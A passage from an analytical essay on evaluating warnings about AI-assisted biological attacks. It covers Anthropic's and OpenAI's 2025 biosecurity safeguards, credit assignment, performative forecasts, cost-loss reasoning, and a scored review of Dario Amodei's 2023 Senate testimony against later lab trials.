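It is still uncertain whether the risk was real. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 in the planning trial was below the 2.8 threshold Anthropic had set. But the average mark with Opus 4 was 63%, give or take 13 points, compared with 25% for the internet-only group. Dividing both ends of that range by 25% gives ratios from 2.0 to 3.0, so the true ratio could have been above or below the threshold. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the protections if they proved unnecessary. Nine months later, it still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk the model posed.

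#### OpenAI's "High" classification

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025 without definitive evidence. According to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it did so because earlier models were already close to the threshold and it believed that several small improvements could together carry a model over it. A month earlier, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI had rejected waiting for an attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who thought that releasing the model without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

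OpenAI said it had consulted outside experts at every stage. Eight people from SecureBio tested the model and found that its ability to search and combine many sources gave it some new capabilities useful to an attacker. The model correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, while the older o3 averaged 1.5.

The clearest sign of outside influence in either company's documents concerns help for trained scientists. OpenAI's High threshold covers help for novices, but experts working on the company's threat model identified a second danger, that the model could directly help people who already had the skills. OpenAI says it added protections against this before launch. Expert advice seems to have led to those protections, although OpenAI doesn't say which expert gave it or what the company would have done otherwise.

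OpenAI had told Axios that safeguards of this sort needed "near perfection". OpenAI's main monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult test. The company had also trained the model to refuse and used reviewers to look for suspicious accounts. In *Risky Business*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative series, Teran called the approach commendable but thought the real test would be how the protections performed in practice. Most people who ask a dangerous question never intend an attack, so even a high rate of blocked requests would show only that the filter stopped certain answers.

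OpenAI's seven outside biosecurity testers gave a mixed answer on whether the risk was real. They thought the model could greatly help graduate students and other people with laboratory experience. They also thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and that some of the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

### Would they have acted anyway?

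OpenAI and Anthropic would quite possibly have acted without outside warnings. Both had written policies, ran their own tests and could see their models improving. OpenAI had already put early versions of its safeguards on o3, which it rated below High capability. Anthropic's chief executive was giving warnings himself, so an outside group can hardly claim all the credit for the company's response.

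The two companies acted within two months of each other, but they may have heard the same experts, noticed the same jump in ability, or worried about looking careless beside a competitor. OpenAI's decision to take the same precaution for GPT-5 is also weak evidence, because the safeguards already existed by then and the company would have had to explain reversing course.

The best argument for giving outsiders more credit is that they helped make these decisions look routine. Both thresholds describe a novice who gets help making a weapon, as many of the early warnings did. SecureBio also supplied tests to both companies. Without this work, a developer in 2025 might have had no threshold and no way of noticing that its model was near one. This influence is real, but credit for it is very hard to divide among particular groups.

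Warnings may also affect when a company acts. If OpenAI would have added the same safeguards six months later without outside advice, the advisers deserve credit only for those six months of protection.

Developers could make it much easier to assign credit by writing down their plans before and after consulting outsiders. The two dated documents could stay private for a year or two. A difference between them would be imperfect evidence that the outsiders changed the plans, because the company might have changed its mind for other reasons, but it would be much better than asking people to remember what they would have done.

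### The credit sum

The first panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed gives an idea of how much credit there is to share. Assuming highly capable AI, its median expert's estimate of the epidemic risk in 2028 fell from 1.25% to 0.4% once strong precautions were in place. The most that everyone involved could claim is therefore

1.25% − 0.4% = 0.85 percentage points

This depends on AI having the assumed ability, which was to enable half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That is a very high bar, given that only about 5% of the beginners with AI completed the core tasks in Active Site's trial. If AI never reaches the level the panel imagined, this calculation gives no credit to anybody. (The precautions might still reduce the risk from people who don't need AI, but the published medians don't show by how much.)

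The 0.85 points also apply to the whole package the experts had assumed: closed models, defences against jailbreaks and mandatory DNA screening. A developer's filter was only one part of that package. When Transformer examined the subject in early 2026, American law didn't require anyone to screen DNA.

Credit is hard to divide because the effect of each part depends on what else is in place. In an invented example, the AI measures alone would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.8%, screening alone would cut it to 0.7%, and both together would cut it to 0.4%.

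| | If it comes first | If it comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI measures | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| DNA screening | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.475 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

If both groups count their measure as though it came first, they claim 1.00 point between them, which is more than the total available. Averaging each group's credit over the possible orders gives shares that add up to the actual total. Economists call this average the *Shapley value*.

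Now take a group whose warning had a 20% chance of being the reason for the AI measures, and suppose there is a 10% chance that AI has the assumed ability in 2028. The group's expected credit is

0.375 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0075 percentage points

The epidemic in question kills more than 100,000 people, so reducing its probability by 0.0075 percentage points saves at least 7.5 lives in expectation for that year. That is a lot for one report to achieve, but far less than the claim "our warning prevented a pandemic" implies. All the inputs are guesses or survey medians, so the calculation is useful mainly because it forces a group to state each guess separately.

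### Open-weight models as a comparison group

An *open-weight* model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, so that anybody can run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in June 2025 that some organisations would not take the precautions it was taking. Comparing users of those organisations' models with users of protected models would not prove that the safeguards work, even if people misused only the unprotected models.

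Comparing misuse of a protected chatbot with misuse of an open-weight model can be misleading because users choose which one to use. For example, 100 people might want help with something dangerous, with 80 using the chatbot and 20 using the open model. If the developer strengthens the chatbot's filter and 60 people switch, misuse of the chatbot falls from 80 to 20 and misuse of the open model rises from 20 to 80. The comparison then makes the filter look very effective, even though the total is still 100.

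The models may also differ in ability, so an open model could attract little misuse because it gives worse advice. Developers can inspect conversations on their own servers, but nobody sees what happens on a private computer, so recorded misuse will be lowest for models that people run privately. DNA screening also complicates the comparison because it protects against users of both kinds of model, much as suppliers' software patches protected countries that had made no repairs of their own.

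A randomised trial avoids most of this. Researchers could give beginners the same harmless laboratory tasks and randomly assign them to use only the internet, a model with a safety filter, the same model without the filter, or an open-weight model. The filter would have to treat the tasks as dangerous, or the trial wouldn't test it. If the open-weight group did as well as the group with the unfiltered model, a filter on one company's product would mostly stop attackers who didn't know about open-weight models. If the open-weight group did no better than the internet-only group, open-weight models would not yet be making the filter less effective.

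Anthropic's risk report makes a related distinction between the risk its models add to what other developers' models already create, and the risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. A developer's safeguards could look excellent by the second measure but achieve little if a rival offers the same help without safeguards.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

The American sociologist Robert Merton described in 1948 how a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can make depositors rush to withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail. He called this a *self-fulfilling prophecy*. A successful warning is the reverse, a self-defeating prophecy. Computer scientists call both *performative predictions*, meaning forecasts that affect the outcomes they are about.

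This breaks the ordinary scoring rules. Suppose an adviser's published probability, p, influences how hard people work to prevent an attack, so that the actual chance is

actual chance = 0.20 − 0.5p

If a forecaster announces a 20% chance of an attack, people take precautions and the chance falls to 10%, so her forecast was too high. If she announces 10%, they take fewer precautions and the chance is 15%, so her forecast was too low. Only a forecast of 13.3% equals the chance that results from announcing it.

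Under the Brier rule, however, the adviser can expect a better score by announcing 22.5% than by announcing 13.3% (0.099 instead of 0.116, where lower is better). Announcing 22.5% lowers the actual chance to 8.75%, which makes the event easier to forecast. The Brier rule rewards honesty only when forecasters can't affect the outcome. Here it rewards the adviser for exaggerating, which also makes everyone safer, at least until people notice and stop believing her.

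The remedy is to state two probabilities, one assuming that people act on the warning and one assuming that they don't. For example, a forecast might put the chance of an epidemic that year at 1.25% without certain precautions and 0.4% with them. Both figures still make sense whatever people decide to do. If governments adopt the precautions and no epidemic follows, the 0.4% forecast scores well and the 1.25% forecast isn't scored, so nobody can cite the lack of an epidemic as proof that 1.25% was wrong.

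The void forecast is still a loss, because the comparison between the two numbers was the reason for listening to the adviser. Developers can avoid this problem when the forecast is about a test, since they can run a model both ways. For example:

> What percentage of a private set of 200 dangerous requests, chosen by an outside body, will the model answer usefully with its filter off, and what percentage with it on?

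Someone might predict that a model will answer 70% of dangerous questions without its filter and 5% with it, and reviewers could check both figures within days. Setting the clock forward on an unrepaired computer tested for the Y2K bug in a similar way. The result would show whether the filter blocks answers, but not how many attacks it prevents.

An adviser who wants credit for influence should register two more probabilities, the chance that the developer acts if she publishes her report and the chance that it acts if she doesn't. If she says 75% and 60%, she is claiming that publication raises the chance of action by 15 percentage points, and readers can object to that figure before the outcome is known and everyone becomes more confident.

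### Was the advice any good?

Advice can be right even when the event it guards against is unlikely. A precaution is worth taking if the reduction in risk multiplied by the loss is greater than the cost:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Here p₀ is the probability of the disaster without the precaution, p₁ is the probability with it, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and C is the cost of the precaution. Meteorologists use a version of this *cost-loss rule* to decide, for instance, when a farmer should pay to protect a crop from frost.

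For a loss of $1 trillion, the invented 0.375-point share for the AI measures makes them worth $3.75 billion a year if AI has the assumed ability. The measures would cost $100 million a year if 100,000 biologists each wasted ten hours at $100 an hour. At that cost, they are worth having if the chance that AI has the ability is more than about 2.7%. A forecaster who thinks it probably doesn't can therefore still favour the filters. A larger loss would strengthen the case, and Anthropic cites one estimate that Covid cost the United States about $16 trillion.

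#### Counting the costs

The ten-hour figure may be far too low. OpenAI set its monitor to catch as much as possible, accepting that it would sometimes block safe uses. On the difficult test, about 35% of what it flagged was not in the dangerous categories.

In ordinary use the proportion could be much worse. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 84% of those but also stops 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million conversations, it blocks 84 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the conversations it blocks are harmless. These rates are invented, but any filter that looks for something rare has this problem.

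Even a correct flag can obstruct an honest scientist, because OpenAI's category of high-risk biology includes work that could lead to vaccines and medicines. OpenAI and Anthropic both exempt vetted users. By February 2026 Anthropic had allowed for up to 10,000 exemptions at one large life sciences company, but its other exemptions outside its government service covered only a few hundred people. Small university laboratories may find it harder to get exemptions. If filters delayed a useful drug by even a few months, the harm could outweigh all the wasted hours in the calculation above.

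*False-alarm fatigue* is the tendency to ignore warnings after several have come to nothing. Suppose a warning that seems mistaken lowers the chance that a government heeds the next one from 80% to 70%, and heeding the next one would be worth $850 million. The first warning then has another expected cost of $85 million. Successful prevention can also make people ignore later warnings, because to most people it looks like a false alarm. An adviser who puts the chance of an attack that year at 2%, and explains why that is enough to act on, has some protection because she has said there will probably be no attack.

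Some of these drawbacks are easier to accept if a precaution is temporary, so Anthropic's statement that it might remove the ASL-3 protections was an important part of the case for adding them. But a company has to keep collecting the evidence that would justify removing them. By February 2026, Anthropic was running its expensive planning trials only on models less capable than its best, and applying ASL-3 to any model comparable to Opus 4. This saved money and was probably safe, but it meant Anthropic was doing less to find out whether the original precaution had been necessary.

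#### Outcome bias

People often judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the person who made it had no way of knowing what would happen. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*. Suppose two ministers both face the 1.25% risk, and one pays for precautions that cut it to 0.4% while the other refuses. The first has a 99.6% chance of ending the year without an attack and appearing to have wasted the money. The second has a 98.75% chance of ending it without an attack and appearing to have been right to dismiss the warning as hype. Tabarrok makes the same point about the captain of the *Titanic*, who is blamed for hitting the iceberg but would have received little credit for avoiding it.

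A fair review judges the ministers by what they knew and estimated at the time. If they wrote down both probabilities, the loss and the cost, a reviewer can later check whether each figure was reasonable. The reviewer can also fault a decision that turned out well, for instance because the ministers never asked how much the filter would hinder scientists.

By that standard, both companies' decisions in 2025 look defensible. Their tests couldn't exclude a serious danger, the possible loss was enormous, and they could loosen the filters later. Nobody had the results of the trial in which beginners gained little from AI when the companies acted, so those results don't make the decisions mistaken. They are a good reason to reconsider how much the filters should block for models of that generation, but more capable models need a new estimate.

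## How does one warning fare under every method?

Dario Amodei warned the US Senate about AI and biological attacks in July 2023, nearly two years before his company, Anthropic, added its ASL-3 protections. His testimony is a good one to score from start to finish because he submitted the exact wording in writing and gave a period of two to three years, which ended on 25 July 2026.

### What Amodei told the senators

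*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) describes six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether AI could supply the expert knowledge needed for some steps toward a biological weapon. People can't find this knowledge on Google or in textbooks. The AI systems of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" without "appropriate guardrails and mitigations". That ability "could greatly widen the range of actors with the technical capability" to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

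So he wrote about what people would be able to do, without predicting that anyone would do it. He was less careful at the hearing, where his conditional claim about ability came to sound like a forecast of harm. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Amodei's opening statement left the guardrails out of that sentence and ended it with "enabling many more actors to carry out large scale biological attacks". Later in the hearing he called the biological risks "likely to come in two to three years", and told the senators to think of 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024". Richard Blumenthal, the senator chairing the hearing, had already said that some witnesses expected severe biological dangers within two years.

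A scorer should mark the written version, which Amodei had time to word, and use the spoken remarks only as clues to what he meant. It divides like this:

| Part | What Amodei claimed |
|---|---|
| Capability | Without adequate safeguards, AI could supply all the missing expert knowledge |
| Risk | Many more people could then have the technical ability to carry out a large attack |
| Timing | This could happen with the systems of July 2025 to July 2026 |
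| Advice | Secure the supply of AI chips and models, make new models pass safety tests, and fund research on testing |

Amodei's forecast included a condition about "appropriate" guardrails, but he hadn't defined the term. Developers did add safeguards, so scorers could disagree about whether to void the forecast. But researchers can remove a model's safeguards and test what it can do. Parry and colleagues mention that Active Site's laboratory trial used some models without their biological safeguards, which comes close to the situation Amodei described.

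### Choosing the probabilities

"Substantial risk" has no agreed number. People will call a one in five chance of something terrible substantial, so 20% is a reasonable low end. The best clue to the high end is that Amodei also said "likely", which some readers take to mean 80%. His remark about 2024 also fits a fairly high figure, since someone who thinks a capability might arrive a year early presumably thinks it has a decent chance of arriving on time.

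Several independent readers, working before anyone knew how the tests and trials would come out, would have chosen a better range.

A range of 20% to 80% gives the capability claim a Brier score between 0.04 and 0.64 whether or not it came true, so the score can't count for or against Amodei. If he had said 60%, he would have scored 0.16 if the claim came true and 0.36 if it didn't, and a scorer could have compared him with other people. The methods can still help decide whether the claim came true.

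### The verdicts

| Method | Verdict on the testimony | Strength | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of attacks | Hardly counts against it | Almost none, about 1.02 to 1 | An official finding that a large-scale attacker relied on AI |
| Registered forecasts | No probability to score, but his dates were closer than the 2025 expert panel's on the virology test | Weak, because he never named that test | A dated document from 2023 with his own test and probability |
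| Capability tests: exams and computer tasks | Support the claim about expert knowledge | Strong for knowledge, weak for practical work | Proof that models still fail at essential steps the tests leave out |
| Capability tests: laboratory trial | Counts against the claim that many more people gained the ability | 7 to 1 for mid-2025 models, perhaps 1.3 to 1 for mid-2026 models | A repeat in which 25% of beginners succeed with AI and 5% without |
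| Near misses | No known plot in which AI clearly supplied the missing expertise | Weak, because reporting is patchy | Court findings that it did |
| Withheld evidence | Unscored | At most 2 to 1 in favour, for a reader with middling trust in Anthropic | A public report by reviewers who have seen the 2023 results |
| Credit for changed behaviour | No sign that the testimony itself changed a decision | Weak | Dated plans from a developer or government that changed because of it |

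The figure for the absence of attacks assumes that the ability Amodei described would raise the annual risk of a large epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, and that AI gained that ability in July 2025.

Amodei's dates look good beside those of the Forecasting Research Institute's first panel. OpenAI's o3 matched top virologists on a virology test 21 months after he testified, years before the panel's median date. He had also made his estimate about a year and a half before the panel did, with less evidence. But SecureBio introduced that test only in spring 2025, as Transformer reports, and a scorer who picks the test afterwards can pick one that favors him. The Institute's second panel offers less support, because its forecasts fall far short of a great widening. After the panelists learned the trial's result, they forecast how many beginners would succeed with AI in a repeat using 2026 models, and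 the middle half of their forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%.

Amodei told the senators that he was giving his findings only "at a very coarse level of detail", and he offered private briefings. He added that the officials who had already heard the results all found them disquieting, but readers cannot check whether that reaction was justified. For a reader who thought there was a 50% chance that Anthropic would have raised the alarm even if the warning were wrong, the hidden findings should at most double the odds that it was right. The danger of disclosing the findings was a fair reason for secrecy in 2023. It is a weaker reason now because developers have long since surpassed the models involved, so Anthropic could show the findings to outside reviewers at less risk.

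The testimony could not have prompted Anthropic's first safeguards against biological misuse, since Amodei reported that the company had already added them. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had also mentioned similar concerns in the Senate before him, in March 2023. Hindustan Times attributes the stricter measures of 2025 in large part to models' high test scores.

None of these methods scores Amodei's advice directly, but later evidence best supports his call to fund research on testing. He said the science of testing AI was "in its infancy", and in 2026, according to Transformer, Anthropic was still "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift". His call for compulsory safety tests may also have been sound, but judging it requires estimates of their costs and of how much they would reduce the risk, and he gave neither. He did concede that strict standards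 might slow AI development substantially. Most companies would be less candid, though a large developer may also gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

### High test scores against the null trial

The tests and the laboratory trial point in opposite directions, and the verdict on Amodei depends mostly on how one reconciles them.

The case for his claim has strengthened since o3. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks that combine biology with programming, and the leading models matched or beat human experts. One model also wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled pieces of DNA. The scores exclude questions a model refused to answer, so they measure ability without the effect of refusals, which is what Amodei was writing about. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, cites a demonstration that current models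 can accurately guide a user through recovering a known virus from synthetic DNA. The review calls the evidence from laboratory work mixed and still relies mainly on the 2025 trial.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, identified flawed planning as a cause of novices' failures. The usual explanation is that beginners lack hands-on skill, which no chatbot can supply. The paper draws on participants' chats and notebooks from the DNA task, which includes an essential planning step that people can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting part of that step right. The notebooks showed that only 29 began their final attempt with a workable plan, and the AI had often given participants bad advice. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate for the practical part could be as high as 12 in 29 (41%),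 rather than 12 in 56 (21%).

If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a sound plan and succeeded at that higher rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the group (32%) would have finished the task, twice the actual 16%. This estimate is optimistic, because people who planned well were probably better at the rest of the work too. The task was also only one of three core tasks.

Hindustan Times similarly quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, as saying that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". This matters for Amodei's claim because developers can correct bad advice in the next model, but a new model won't improve people's manual skills. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, and think a new trial could find more uplift.

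In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so relying on attackers' inexperience for protection is unwise. Their combined laboratory experience of about 60 years deserves some respect, but the virologists who tried to predict the trial were experienced too, and they overestimated the beginners most. However, a determined attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks.

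The dates also weaken the trial as evidence against Amodei. It ran from June to August 2025, around the two-year mark, so it tested about the earliest models that his period covers. If "greatly widen" means that three times as many beginners would succeed, the trial counts against that claim by 7 to 1 for those models. For the models of mid-2026, it counts for much less. Suppose that the newer models do triple the success rate, that there is a 30% chance the older ones already did, and that otherwise the older ones had no effect. The trial's result would then be

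0.3 × 1/7 + 0.7 ≈ 0.74

times as probable as it would be if neither generation helped. That is odds of only 1.3 to 1 against the claim. The 30% is a guess, but the odds stay below 2 to 1 unless it rises to nearly 60%.

A trial with newer models would settle more than further argument about the old trial, but nobody seems to have published one by the end of November 2026. On 6 November, Rodriguez and colleagues still treated such studies as future work. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a trial every six months, which would have produced two more by the summer of 2026. It describes a shortage of capable staff, especially operations staff, as a bigger obstacle than a shortage of money.

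For now, Amodei seems to have been right that AI would acquire much of the expert knowledge he had in mind, and roughly right about when. The tests cover only some of the missing pieces, so they don't prove that AI can fill in "all" of them. It is still unclear whether many more people can carry out an attack as a result, so a scorer should record that part as unresolved.

### The same table for a sceptical paper

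In December 2024, about halfway between the testimony and the end of its period, Peppin and colleagues published *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which called the existing studies "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in their methods and openness. That is a judgement of the evidence as it stood, so it can be checked by reading those studies, and nothing that AI did in 2025 or 2026 can make it false.

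The argument by Peppin and colleagues holds up well. The earliest study they discuss had between nine and twelve students and no comparison with the internet. RAND's study had only 45 participants, and Anthropic's report left out basic details. But Peppin and colleagues overreach in places. In one caption, they claim that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, although in the table above it they list the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. They also conclude that chatbots did not "meaningfully increase the risk" of an attack, but studies that small could easily have missed a modest effect.

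The review offered no conclusions about later models and said it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility that AI could add to the risk. It forecast that biological design tools would improve more slowly and less predictably than other kinds of AI, but it gave no date or measure, so nobody can score that forecast.

| Method | Verdict on the paper | Strength | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
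| Absence of attacks | Fits their view that AI posed no immediate threat in 2024 | Almost none | Proof that an attacker relied on a model from 2024 |
| Registered forecasts | Nothing to score | None | A dated probability from any of its authors |
| Capability tests: exams and computer tasks | Count against their advice to concentrate on models built for biology | Moderate | Evidence that specialised biological training explains the general models' scores |
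| Capability tests: laboratory trial | Supports their view of the models of 2024 | Fair, since newer models gave beginners no clear help | A trial in which models from 2024 helped a great deal |
| Near misses | No known case contradicts it | Weak | A court finding that AI supplied key expertise to a plotter in 2024 |
| Withheld evidence | They relied on published studies, which anyone can check | Strong for what was public | Release of private results from 2024 that show a large effect |
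| Credit for changed behaviour | No sign that the paper changed a decision | Weak | Planning documents for a trial or policy that cite it |

The advice about models built for biology has held up worst. Four months after the paper appeared, a general-purpose model matched the best virologists on troubleshooting. The paper's wording allows a more generous reading, because it also called for attention to language models trained to do well at relevant biological tasks. Its other advice was better. It called for controlled experiments and for research on every stage between an idea and an attack. In 2024 the paper identified no experiment that connected a chatbot's information to any later stage, a gap that Active Site's trial partly filled.

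The testimony and the paper could both be right, because Amodei made a claim about the systems of 2025 and 2026, while Peppin and colleagues assessed the evidence available in 2024.

### A blank record for the next warning

A scorer could take only the claim, a time period and a loosely worded condition from Amodei's testimony, and had to guess the rest. An organization could avoid this by publishing the form below with its next warning. It should fill in a separate copy for each claim and leave the original entries visible if it later changes its mind. The form works equally well for someone who thinks the danger is overblown.

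| Field | What to enter | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One event or ability, with a threshold that a stranger could apply | |
| Probability | A single number, or a range with both ends stated | |
| Date | The deadline for the event, and a later one for the finding | |
| Condition | What must happen first, how to tell whether it has, and its probability | |
| Settling source | Who decides, who replaces them if they stay silent, and what an unknown answer means | |
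| Proxy and its weight | The test to use in the meantime, and how many times likelier each result is if the claim is true than if it is false | |
| Sealed evidence | What the organization is withholding and why, the hash of the file, who may review it, and a review date | |
| Expected effect of action | The probability of the harm if people follow the advice and if they don't, and the chance that they act with and without this warning | |
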